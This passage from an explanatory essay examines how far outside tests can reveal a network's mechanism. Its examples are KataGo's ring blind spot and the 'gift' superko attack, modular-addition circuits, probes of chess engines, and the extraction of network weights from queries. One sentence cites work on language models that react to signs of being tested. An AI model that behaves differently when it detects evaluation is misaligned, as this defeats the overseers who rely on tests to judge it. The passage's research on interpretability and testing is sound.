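Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far the result should lower confidence in Wu's explanation. The numbers here are only illustrative. Start with a probability of 0.7 that the explanation is right in outline, close to Wu's own figure. If it is right, give the transformer a 0.5 chance of losing to rings, since Wu had said beforehand that it "could go either way". If it is wrong, suppose that the chance is 0.8, because the real cause is then more likely to be something that the two engines share. After the transformer loses, the probability that the explanation is right becomes:

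(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.35 / 0.59 ≈ 0.59

This is a modest fall, and it depends heavily on the 0.8, which nobody has measured:

| Chance that the transformer loses if Wu is wrong | Probability that Wu is right after it loses |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.59 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 |

The number is hard to estimate because it is an average over every rival explanation. Suppose there are only two rivals and they are equally likely. The transformer loses with probability, say, 0.95 if self-play caused the weakness, but only 0.05 if KataGo can't detect large rings. The average is 0.5, and the result leaves confidence in Wu's explanation unchanged.

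Even the bottom row of the table is far from disproving the explanation. The transformer's loss could do that only if the explanation made the loss unlikely. The account on which KataGo can't see the whole ring does make it unlikely. If that account also started with a probability of 0.7, and the loss had a 0.05 chance if the account is true and 0.8 if it is false, the loss would lower the account's probability to about 0.13.

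### Evidence that architecture matters

Other researchers have had more success combining the two architectures. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes ResTNet, which alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. (This Wu is not KataGo's author.) The researchers compared a version with seven convolutional and three transformer blocks to a network of ten convolutional blocks. Both learned from a million games between strong human players. The researchers then took 24 positions with a ring already on the board, from the original adversary's games against KataGo, and had each network play each position against the adversary 30 times.

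The convolutional network lost to the attack in 70.4% of these games and the hybrid in 23.9%. The confidence intervals are about three percentage points either way, so chance does not explain the gap. The hybrid was also better at predicting who would own each point at the end of the game, with a mean squared error of 1.07 compared with 2.58. These predictions run from −1 for White to 1 for Black, so a confident mistake has a squared error of 4 and a prediction of zero has a squared error of 1. An average of 1.07 is therefore not very good. It could mean that the hybrid was unsure about most rings, or that it was right about three-quarters of them and confidently wrong about the rest, which would roughly match its loss rate.

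This is some evidence that architecture matters. It doesn't contradict the transformer engine's defeat, because convolutions could make the error more likely without being necessary for it. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the hybrid. KataGo's later networks also resisted the original adversary and then lost to a retrained one, as did the transformer engine. In *ResTNet*, an earlier version of the paper, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) suggest that training the hybrid by self-play might reduce its losses further. This is far from certain, because the transformer engine learned by self-play and still lost.

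It is also unclear which disadvantage of convolutions the hybrid overcame. The convolutional network had about twenty convolutional layers and lacked KataGo's global pooling, so information could barely cross the board, let alone follow a long, winding ring. That network may have been unable to process the whole ring, even if KataGo can. The hybrid was also better at ladders. Probes trained on the networks' activations predicted whether a ladder would succeed with 80% accuracy for the hybrid and 59% for the convolutional network. A ladder can stretch across the whole board, but it does not close into a loop, so double counting cannot explain this improvement, while better handling of long patterns in general explains both gains.

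The comparison also weakens the case that self-play causes the error. The convolutional network learned from human games, without self-play, and still lost most of the ring positions. Some of those losses may reflect general weakness, since the network was much smaller than KataGo, but neither convolutions nor self-play appears to be necessary for the error. Large rings would have been rare in training for KataGo, the transformer engine and this network. This part of Wu's explanation has held up best, as long as "rare" also covers unfamiliar kinds of ring.

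Before building the transformer, the FAR.AI team trained convolutional networks with larger kernels, so that each convolution covered a wider patch of the board, and found no improvement on rings. This also counts against the idea that KataGo's errors come from the limited reach of its convolutions. One team member gave two reasons for caution. A network with larger kernels has less need to rely on nearby points but may still tend to do so. The team had also trained these networks on old KataGo games instead of new self-play. Those games came from players with the original blind spot, so they contained few rings and few examples of a player exploiting one.

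KataGo adopted transformers in 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a Go analysis service that uses the new networks, reports much stronger analysis at almost the same speed and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but gives no results for rings. Even if the new networks scored well on known ring positions, the improvement could come from the data rather than the architecture, because KataGo's recent games included ring positions and the networks may have learned from them. A better experiment would train a convolutional network and a transformer on the same games, and then train a new adversary against each.

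### Testing the count from outside

None of these experiments tests whether the network counts anything twice, but the relay explanation does lead to predictions about the outputs. If KataGo counts a ring's eyes twice, it should treat a ring with one eye as safe and judge a ring with no eyes correctly, because twice zero is still zero. If it counts liberties twice, it should be overconfident about both. An experimenter could compare such rings using only the value output, in positions where the ring can't capture the group inside it, since a capture could create another eye. If KataGo were clearly more overconfident about the one-eyed rings, that would favour eyes over liberties. It would not show that the network counts by passing totals from stone to stone, because any other method that mistakes one eye for two would give the same result.

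In the Go Magic interview, Wu mentions a rule of thumb that also fails on rings. Players can usually tell whether an eye is real by looking at the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent controls two or more of them, the eye is normally false, meaning that its owner will eventually have to fill it. Some ring-shaped groups survive with two eyes that look false by this test, so a network that relied on the rule would be too pessimistic about them. The attack works because KataGo is too optimistic, so the rule can't explain this error on its own, though it may explain other mistakes about rings.

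### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack on KataGo that doesn't use a ring. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, though it worked less well when KataGo searched more. They call it the gift attack, because KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit:

1. KataGo adds a second stone to a single stone of its own.
2. The adversary captures both by playing one stone.
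3. KataGo would now like to capture that stone in return, but this would restore the board to its state before the gift, which the rules forbid.

Superko is the rule against repeating an earlier board position. Its strict form forbids any repetition, while a looser form forbids it only when the same player would be next to move. The looser form would allow KataGo to recapture here, because it was KataGo's turn before the gift and would be the adversary's turn after the recapture. The adversary arranges the position so that one of its dead groups comes back to life when KataGo can't recapture.

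Wu changed the superko rule in these positions and found that the network's raw predictions did not vary. The network is therefore not using the rule there, unless two internal effects cancel out exactly. Wu guesses that the network overgeneralises. The choice of superko rule almost never matters, and similar shapes are harmless in ordinary games, so little in training would have taught it the exception.

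Even with this result, the activations may contain information about the rule. The rule is part of the network's input, and many layers might preserve it without any effect on the final prediction. A probe might recover it easily. The network might also use the rule in other positions, where a repetition is closer or more common.

Tseng and colleagues go further than their evidence when they write that the best Go programs fail to represent cyclic shapes. They measured wins and losses, so this is a guess about what the programs represent. Taken literally, it is also hard to reconcile with the earlier input edits, in which a single stone that closed a ring greatly changed KataGo's evaluation. The output could not have changed like that unless the network's activations distinguished closed rings from open ones in some way.

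## Why the same behaviour can come from different mechanisms

Experiments from the outside have ruled out some explanations of KataGo's ring error, but they have not shown how the network counts anything. A general argument suggests that such experiments never could:

1. Different mechanisms can produce the same outputs.
2. Black-box evidence consists only of outputs.
3. Therefore, black-box evidence cannot tell those mechanisms apart.

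Different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, so black-box evidence, which by definition consists only of inputs and outputs, may not show which mechanism a network uses. This is a case of underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence fits two or more incompatible explanations. No black-box test can distinguish mechanisms that produce the same outputs on every possible input, but if they match only on the inputs tried so far, the next test might distinguish them. An experimenter usually has other evidence as well. She may know the network's architecture and training data, which make some mechanisms more likely than others.

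### What behaviour reveals about a simple machine

Edward Moore studied the problem for simple machines in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). A sequential machine has a finite number of internal states. Each input moves it to a new state, and the state determines the output. An experimenter can enter inputs and read outputs but can't open the machine. Moore proved that for any finite experiment on a completely unknown machine, some other machine would give the same results but behave differently in a later experiment. For example, the other machine might match the first for a thousand steps and then get stuck. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language models that can react to signs of being tested. A finite set of tests can only narrow such a model down to a class of models that behave alike in those tests.

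Moore also showed that if the experimenter knows the machine's maximum number of states in advance, and the machine can always get from any state to any other, she can learn from a long enough experiment how it would behave in every later one.

Another of Moore's theorems, which *Inexhaustible uncertainty* compares to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, concerns a machine whose design is already known. Even if an experimenter can distinguish any two of the machine's states, she may be unable to find out which state it started in. Moore's example has four states. Three of them, A, B and C, give the same output. The input 0 sends A and C to the same state, and the input 1 sends A and B to the same state, so whichever input she tries first, she can no longer distinguish A from either C or B. This problem disappears if she can restart the machine from the same state, as she can with a Go network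 by entering the same position again.

Even unlimited testing leaves some questions open. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, describes what we can learn from a machine's complete behaviour. Two input sequences belong to the same group if the machine's later outputs would be the same after either one, whatever input follows. The number of groups equals the number of states in the smallest machine with that behaviour. This machine is unique, apart from the names of its states.

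Suppose a machine reads 0s and 1s and reports whether it has seen an odd number of 1s. It only needs to keep track of whether the count so far is odd or even, so the smallest such machine has two states. A four-state machine could do the same task by counting the 1s from 0 to 3, starting again from 0, and reporting "odd" in states 1 and 3. Both machines give the same output for every input sequence. We can therefore work out from behaviour alone the smallest machine that could produce it, but not which machine somebody built.

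The theorem also shows that behaviour can reveal something about a machine's internal states. Any machine that correctly reports whether it has read an odd or even number of 1s must be in different states in the two cases. The same inference applies to KataGo's closed and open rings. But this inference identifies only the distinctions a machine must make, and the machine may make others. The four-state machine also distinguishes one 1 from three, and a probe could decode this from its state, although swapping state 1 for state 3 would never change an output.

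### Lookup tables and mental images

Ned Block described a more extreme case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place within, say, an hour. Their machine searches the list for one that begins like the current conversation and replies with the next line. It could pass for a person for an hour, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it.

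Block was arguing about what intelligence is, so he needed the table only to be possible, even if nobody could build it. For a claim about an actual network, however, size matters. Each of the 361 points on a Go board can be empty, black or white, which gives about 10¹⁷² arrangements (some of them illegal). KataGo's networks have tens of millions of weights or more, far too few to store a separate answer for each arrangement, so a complete lookup table is not a serious explanation of how they play. They could still contain smaller tables of familiar shapes.

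A similar argument arose in psychology, in a dispute about mental images. Some psychologists thought people store images in a picture-like format. Others thought people store propositions, which are abstract statements about, for example, how the lines of a letter meet. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone can't settle this, because a difference in the processes that operate on a representation can compensate for a difference in the representation itself.

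His proof starts with a model that encodes what a person sees as a representation x, changes x with a process T, and turns the result into a response with a process D. Let f be a translation into another format that preserves every distinction, and f⁻¹ the translation back. A rival model that stores f(x) can use these processes:

T*(y) = f(T(f⁻¹(y)))

D*(y) = D(f⁻¹(y))

The rival model translates its representation back into the original model's, does what the original would have done, and translates the result again, so it gives the same responses. It can also match the original's reaction times if its operations are fast enough to leave time for the translations. Anderson argued that too little was known about the brain to rule this out.

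Two different models can predict the same behaviour without either being contrived. In Anderson's example, people see a rotated letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. In a picture model, the mind stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares and rotates the grid in small steps until the letter is upright. In a propositional model, the mind stores a list of lines and angles, including the letter's orientation, and changes the orientation in equally small steps. Both models predict that people will take longer when the letter is further from upright. Anderson saw no reason to think that changing an orientation number gradually is more arbitrary than rotating a picture gradually.

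Zenon Pylyshyn replied in *Validating Computational Models* (1979) that reproducing behaviour is too weak a test. In his view, a psychological model should also use operations available to the mind, and the same ones for every task. A model that can adjust its processes separately for each result explains little. Hayes-Roth also argued, in *Distinguishing theories of representation* (1978), that Anderson's theorem does not support his conclusions. Anderson answered both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979).

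Anderson's theorem shows that a rival exists, but not that the rival is as simple as the original. He accepted that parsimony and efficiency might narrow the choice, and that decisive physiological evidence could settle it. Researchers can easily get the equivalent evidence for neural networks, because they can record and change every activation. Without that evidence, his point about processes still applies, which is why we can't tell from KataGo's value output whether the network has a bad liberty count or a good one that later layers misuse.

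### Two ways to add on a clock

Block's machine and Anderson's rival models of the mind were hypothetical, so training could still nearly always lead to the same mechanism for a given task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Clock and the Pizza*, using a task simple enough to analyse completely. They trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 59, which means adding them and subtracting 59 if the total is 59 or more. For each pair of numbers, the network scores all 59 possible answers, and the answer with the highest score is its output.

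Before adding, the network must convert each number into a list of values, called an embedding, which training adjusts. In the networks the researchers analysed in most detail, the embeddings placed the numbers around circles, like the hours on a clock. But two networks with such circles added in different ways.

An ordinary clock with twelve hours makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Each hour takes up 30°, and 0 stands for 12 o'clock. To add 10 and 3, a network that uses the clock algorithm does the following:

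1. It represents 10 by the point at 300°, with coordinates (0.5, −0.866), and 3 by the point at 90°, with coordinates (0, 1).
2. It adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates. The new first coordinate is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866, and the new second coordinate is (−0.866) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
3. The result, (0.866, 0.5), is the point at 30°, which stands for 1. The answer 1 gets the highest score, 1.0, while its neighbours 0 and 2 get 0.87 and the opposite hour, 7, gets −1.

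The pizza algorithm starts from the same two points but takes their midpoint instead of adding their angles. The midpoint, (0.25, 0.067), lies inside the circle in the direction of 15°, which is half of 30°. Every other pair whose sum is 1 also has its midpoint on the line through the centre at 15°, on one side of the centre or the other. Each possible answer has its own line. The points closest to a given line form two opposite slices of the circle, like slices of a pizza, and the network finds which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

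To do this, it needs to double the midpoint's angle, which it can do approximately because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly equal to cos 2t. In the example, a simple version of this calculation gives (0.183, 0.095), which points toward 27°. The nearest hour is 1, at 30°, so the answer is right even though the calculation is approximate.

The pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 9 and 3, although the sums are 2 and 0. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The networks reduce the problem by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, it got 32.8% of its answers right, compared with 91.4% when they kept three.

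The complete pizza and clock networks both answered all 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions correctly, so an experimenter could not tell from the answers which network she had.

She could find out if she also saw the scores. In the pizza algorithm, the score depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is only 0.26 from the centre, so the score for the correct answer is about a quarter of what it would be for two equal numbers. In the clock algorithm the distance makes no difference. Zhong and colleagues turned this into a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and is low when distance matters a lot. They also measured whether a small change to the first number's embedding affects a score in the same way as a change to the second's:

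| | Pizza network | Clock network |
|---|---|---|
| Operation it needs | Absolute value | Multiplication |
| Distance irrelevance (from scores only) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Similarity of response to the two embeddings | 99% | 33% |

The first measurement is black-box evidence, and Zhong and colleagues treat it as the decisive sign of the pizza algorithm. So the two networks satisfy the first premise of the underdetermination argument only if "outputs" means final answers. This is a good reason to record all of a system's outputs, including probabilities.

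But the scores are useful in this way only if you have both algorithms in mind, and the researchers worked out the pizza algorithm with the help of circles they found inside the network. The scores also can't identify a particular circuit. Zhong and colleagues proved that any weighted sum of the coordinates that treats the two numbers alike depends on distance in the same way, so they define the pizza algorithm by its pattern of scores rather than by its steps.

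Whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms depends on how much detail the description includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examines one of the same pizza networks alongside a clock network and argues that both use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, remainders can be enough to identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number below 12 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 4. In the networks, each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, such as every fourth number, and only the correct answer gets strong support from all the groups.

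The two descriptions are compatible. The networks use different methods to combine two numbers on one circle, but the same method to combine the results from several circles. Someone who claims that a network uses a certain algorithm therefore has to say which steps of the algorithm the claim covers.

### How much evidence a claim needs

In the preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate how many experiments it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism, such as the claim that patching two particular units changes a network's answer more than 90% of the time. The number depends on how hard it is to distinguish the real mechanism from the most similar mechanism for which the claim would be false.

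The measure of this is the information distance, D*. For a single trial, take the probability of the observed result under the real mechanism, divide it by the probability under the falsifying one, and take the logarithm. The average over possible results is the information that the trial gives on average, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL). It is zero when the two mechanisms give every result the same probability. If an experimenter spends a fraction w_a of her trials on experiment a, then

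D* = max over w of [ min over falsifying mechanisms of Σ w_a × KL_a ]

She chooses the best mix of experiments and then faces the most similar falsifying mechanism. If D* is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. If it is positive, and she accepts a probability of at most α of confirming a false claim, any method that is sure to confirm the true one needs on average at least

log(1/α) / D*

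trials, using natural logarithms. In the patching example, suppose that the true success rate is 94% and that α is 5%. D* is then about 0.0102 and the minimum is 293 trials. If the true rate is 91%, D* falls to about 0.00057 and the minimum rises to about 5,230. The methods that He and colleagues recommend needed roughly four times the minimum in both cases.

#### Behavioural twins

Their clearest example of a zero distance is a pair of networks with four on–off units each. In the recurrent network, every unit reads the other three and switches on if an odd number of them are on, with some random errors. The other network is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it with 69.7% accuracy. The experimenter sets one unit and reads an output two steps later.

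In the chain, the signal passes through two links. The output matches the input if both links copy correctly or both make an error:

0.697² + 0.303² ≈ 0.578

In the recurrent network, the input reaches the output by three routes, and every other starting value reaches it by two. Only whether a total is odd or even matters, so pairs of copies cancel, leaving one copy of the input. After the random errors, the output matches the input with the same probability of 0.578, whatever state the other units started in. Trials of this kind therefore give no evidence about which network is which.

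But their internal organisation is very different. He and colleagues measure it with integrated information, which is roughly how much causal influence a system would lose if it were cut into parts in the least damaging way. It is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain. Some theorists identify this quantity with consciousness, which is highly controversial, but here it matters only as a property of the mechanism that can be computed exactly.

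The networks give matching outputs only at a delay of two steps, so an experimenter who could read the output after one step or three would see a difference. He and colleagues prove that, for any delay, every recurrent network of this type has a matching feed-forward network, but their general construction needs a new copy of all the units for every step. These matches show that one fixed kind of black-box test may not distinguish recurrence from a feed-forward chain, however often somebody repeats it, but they don't show that black-box evidence can never do so. Recording one additional unit inside the network distinguishes the two with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

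#### Recordings that miss what matters

Internal recordings can have the same limitation. In one experiment, He and colleagues recorded three of the four units one step after an intervention. Because each unit updates separately, the reliability of the missing unit did not affect the recording, but it could change the integrated information by up to 1.13 bits. The maximum for any four-unit system is 1.21 bits. However many such trials were run, any valid 95% interval would have to be at least 1.02 bits wide on average.

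Longer recordings do not always solve the problem. In a five-unit network with two hidden units, recordings of the other three depended only on the product of two numbers that describe how reliable the hidden units were. Values of 0.8 and 0.4 have the same product as 0.64 and 0.5, so no recording of those three units could distinguish the two pairs, but directly changing one of the hidden units distinguished them. The underdetermination argument therefore applies to any fixed set of measurements, inside or outside the network. Internal access helps because it lets a researcher choose different measurements.

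#### Equal accuracy, different circuits

He and colleagues also looked for differences between networks that perform equally well. They trained 30 small recurrent networks to report whether a sequence contained an odd number of 1s, the same task as in the Myhill–Nerode example. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then patched some of each network's six hidden units with activations from another sequence, and looked for the smallest set of units that would make the network give the other sequence's answer more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

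The same method gave different results for language models. The models had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, the smallest sufficient set had three attention heads, the components that move information between words. Five models with the same architecture, trained by another group, needed two each. In Qwen2.5, a more recent family, three models recalled countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy. The smallest sufficient set had two heads in the model with 1.5 billion parameters, but three in both a smaller and a larger model.

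These are real internal differences that accuracy doesn't reveal, but they are smaller than the one between the clock and pizza algorithms. One network may spread a value over three units and another over two, and both may then process it in the same way. The counts also depend on the threshold. At 95% instead of 90%, two of the five models that resemble GPT-2 need three heads rather than two.

The amount of evidence needed also depends on the form of the claim. For capital cities in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, He and colleagues needed 100 trials to establish that some set of three heads is sufficient. Establishing that no pair is sufficient took 114,148 trials, because they had to rule out every pair. A less careful method tests all the candidate sets on one batch of sentences and takes the answer directly from the results. With 100 sentences, it accepted claims that were false by half a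 percentage point 38% of the time, because a set could pass by luck.

### When outputs reveal the weights

For some networks, the outputs contain enough information to recover the weights. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero when their total input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. The output of such a network changes along straight lines, with a bend wherever a unit switches on or off. Take a network with a single unit:

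output = 3 × max(0, 2x − 4)

An experimenter who tries different values of x will find that the output is zero up to x = 2 and then rises by 6 each time x increases by 1. The bend and the slope determine the network, except for a harmless ambiguity in the scale of its weights. The formulas 3 × max(0, 2x − 4) and 6 × max(0, x − 2) describe the same function, because doubling a unit's outgoing weight compensates for halving its incoming ones.

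David Rolnick and Konrad Kording extended this idea to networks with several layers in *Reverse-engineering deep ReLU networks* (2020). With two or more inputs, the bends form boundaries. The boundary for a unit in the first layer is straight, and its direction gives the unit's incoming weights up to scale. The boundary for a later unit changes direction where it crosses the boundary of an earlier one, which shows how the two are connected. In many cases this is enough to recover the whole network, except for the scale of each unit's weights and the order of units within a layer. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov recovered a digit-recognition network with 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using about three million queries. The outputs of their copy differed from the original's by at most about 0.00000003.

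This is a serious objection to the first premise. If the outputs determine the weights, no other network with the same architecture behaves identically on all inputs, except rescaled or reordered versions of the original. The experimenter can then also run probes and patching on her copy, so black-box access gives her everything she needs to gather mechanistic evidence.

Carlini and colleagues assume, however, that the attacker knows the architecture, can enter any real numbers as input, and sees the output with very high precision. They also assume that the network consists of ordinary ReLU layers. Someone playing against a Go program sees only moves, and can't approach a bend in tiny steps because each point on the board is empty, black or white. A chatbot user can enter only text and often sees only text in return. Neither could detect weights that affect the output only for inputs they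 can't enter.

Even recovering all of a network's weights from outside would leave its algorithm unknown. KataGo's weights are public, but the algorithm they implement is still unknown. Zhong and colleagues had their networks' weights from the start, since they trained them, but they still had to work out what algorithm the multiplications and additions carried out. A later analysis of the same weights arrived at a different, more abstract description, so more than one explanation can remain possible even with full access.

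### Whether background knowledge settles the choice

Nobody who explains a network considers every possible machine. A common reply to the underdetermination argument is that architecture, training data and a preference for simplicity usually leave only one plausible candidate. Bayes' rule shows what this reply requires. If mechanisms A and B give the same probability to everything the experimenter observes, her observations cancel out:

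P(A | outputs) / P(B | outputs) = P(A) / P(B)

If A was nine times as likely as B before the tests, it is still nine times as likely afterwards, however many tests there were. The greater confidence in A comes entirely from background knowledge, but people can easily think it came from the tests.

Background knowledge can be a very good guide to which mechanism a network uses. Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with progressively stronger attention, the part of a transformer that can multiply its inputs. Among networks with circular embeddings, those with weak attention mostly learned the pizza algorithm, while those with strong attention mostly learned the clock. Someone who knew a new network's width and attention strength could often predict its algorithm without examining its internals. Results from He and colleagues also offer some support. In all five of the models that resemble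 GPT-2, the smallest sufficient pair had one head in layer 8 and another in layer 9 or 10, although each model started from different random weights.

But these regularities came from examining the insides of many similar networks, and guesses made without such information have a poor record on this task. Earlier researchers had found the clock algorithm, which is easy for people to understand. But among the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy on the same data, only 34% had circular embeddings. In networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. These percentages depend on the mixture of designs they tried, but most of the networks used neither the clock nor the pizza.

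Simplicity is also an unreliable guide to which mechanism a network has learned. The clock algorithm may look simpler, but the pizza algorithm is easier for a network made of ReLU layers because it needs no multiplication. Training doesn't necessarily find the smallest mechanism either. A single on–off unit could track whether a sequence has contained an odd number of 1s, but by He and colleagues' measure, none of their 30 networks relied on only one. A useful judgement of simplicity would have to consider what a given architecture learns easily, which is hard to know before examining several trained networks.

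Wu's explanation of the ring error uses this better kind of simplicity, which is how easily convolutions could learn the relay. This makes the relay more plausible than an arbitrary method that fails on rings, but not more plausible than another method that would be just as easy to learn and would fail on the same rings.

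## Reading information out of activations

Two networks that give the same outputs may still differ in what their activations contain. The usual tool for finding out is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by its own weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The numbers h₁ to hₙ are the activations, and training sets the weights and the constant b. For a quantity such as a liberty count, the score is the probe's prediction. For a yes-or-no property, a further step turns the score into a probability:

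probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

If the activations are 1, 0 and 2, the weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, and b is −1.5, then the score is 1.5 and the probability is 82%.

A researcher who wants to probe a network goes through four steps:

1. She chooses a property and labels a large set of inputs with its correct value.
2. She runs the network on these inputs and records the activations at one layer.
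3. She adjusts the probe's weights until its predictions fit the labels as well as possible. The network's own weights stay as they are.
4. She tests the probe on inputs that she kept out of its training.

A probe's test result means little until researchers compare it with guessing. In Sokoban, the player will never push a box off most of the squares, so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore scored their probes separately on each possible answer and averaged the scores, which gives rare answers as much weight as common ones.

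### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) is an early large study of this kind. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so any human concepts in its network can't have come from human games or labels.

McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a board position. One of the simplest is 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. They took many concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess engine with separate hand-written formulas for material, mobility, king safety, threats and so on. They wrote another 116 themselves, for features such as pins and forks. Because a computer could label every position, they could train a probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 blocks of layers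 and at many points during the network's training.

The positions came from 100,000 games in a database of human play. A block has 16,384 activations, which is enough for a probe to fit accidental patterns, so the researchers penalised large weights in a way that set most of them to zero. They measured how well probes predicted quantities by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average.

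Many concepts became much easier to decode after about 32,000 of the million training steps. Stockfish's total score for a position was barely decodable early on, but from 64,000 steps, probes predicted it with an r² above 0.75 after ten blocks. Probes also detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and were more accurate at deeper layers. McGrath and colleagues inferred that the network looks at least one move ahead without the search. A second training run gave very similar results.

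Some concepts, especially ones about pawns, were never decodable. Others, including the difference in material, were easiest to decode in an early block and much harder in later ones. The researchers suggested that the network uses this information in further calculations and then discards it, or stores it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

In 12 of the positions where the probe's prediction differed most from Stockfish's score, the prediction was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for such captures, because its search plays out exchanges before applying the formula. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so registering possible captures is more useful to its network.

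McGrath and colleagues concluded that AlphaZero's representations are closely related to many human concepts, on the assumption that a concept is represented where a linear probe can predict it. They described their evidence as correlational, not causal, and did not conclude that the network uses the concepts. They accepted that a probe might be detecting something that only accompanies the concept, and they saw no value of r² at which a concept definitely counts as present.

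The comparisons across blocks are better evidence than any single score. The researchers trained every probe the same way on the same positions, so when accuracy rises from one block to the next, the network must have made the information easier to read.

### Newer work on chess

Later researchers have probed for properties that are much harder to compute from the board. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading neural chess engine. In positions where the network found a single best line, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Such a probe is unlikely to compute that move itself. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to positions up to seven moves ahead and found signs that the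 network considers several lines of play.

Leela's network also illustrates how little decodability can reveal about the final output. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the network's final output was a different move, so the network failed all of them. Probes still decoded the move after next in the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles that the network solved. The same probes on an untrained network also did worse on the failed puzzles, so at least part of the gap may come from the positions themselves.

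Other researchers no longer start from a list of human concepts. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes how researchers searched AlphaZero's activations for new concepts without using human labels. They kept a concept only if they could teach it to another AI system, and then had four of the world's top grandmasters study examples. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a method that splits the network's computation into many small features, which researchers interpret afterwards. This avoids the risk of finding only the concepts they looked for, but someone still has to interpret each feature.

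### Why high accuracy is weak evidence of use

A network's layers can preserve, lose or rearrange information about the input, but they can't add any, so anything a probe recovers about a chess position was already on the board. McGrath and colleagues compare this to an encrypted photograph, which contains as much information as the original but is much harder to understand. Probe accuracy therefore measures how accessible a property is to a particular kind of probe. A flexible probe may itself have computed the property, as with liberties in Go.

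The network may instead represent a different property that usually occurs with the one the researcher chose. In chess, many properties can't vary independently. If a queen is pinned to its own king, moving it out of danger would put the king in check, so editing the move can't change one fact without changing the other. Testing on new positions won't reveal that the researcher has mistaken one property for the other if the two still occur together in those positions.

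### Control tasks

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a probe labelling each word's part of speech could recognise the word "walk" and memorise that it is a verb, without reading any grammatical information.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how well a probe can memorise. They give every word in the vocabulary a random label and use that label wherever the word appears, so "walk" might count as a preposition in every sentence. The network has never had any reason to learn these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising words and memorising what goes with each. The difference between its accuracy on the real task and on the control task is its selectivity. Take two imaginary probes:

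| | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 97% | 93% | 4 points |
| Probe B | 92% | 61% | 31 points |

Probe A is more accurate, but it does almost as well on meaningless labels, so its 97% accuracy could come mostly from memorising. Probe B is much worse at memorising and still gets 92% on the real task, so its result is better evidence that the activations contain grammatical information.

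Hewitt and Liang found a similar contrast in ELMo, an early language model. A small neural-network probe with two hidden layers scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 93.2% on the control. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, so its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was 22 points higher with almost the same accuracy on parts of speech.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words, which helps a probe memorise.

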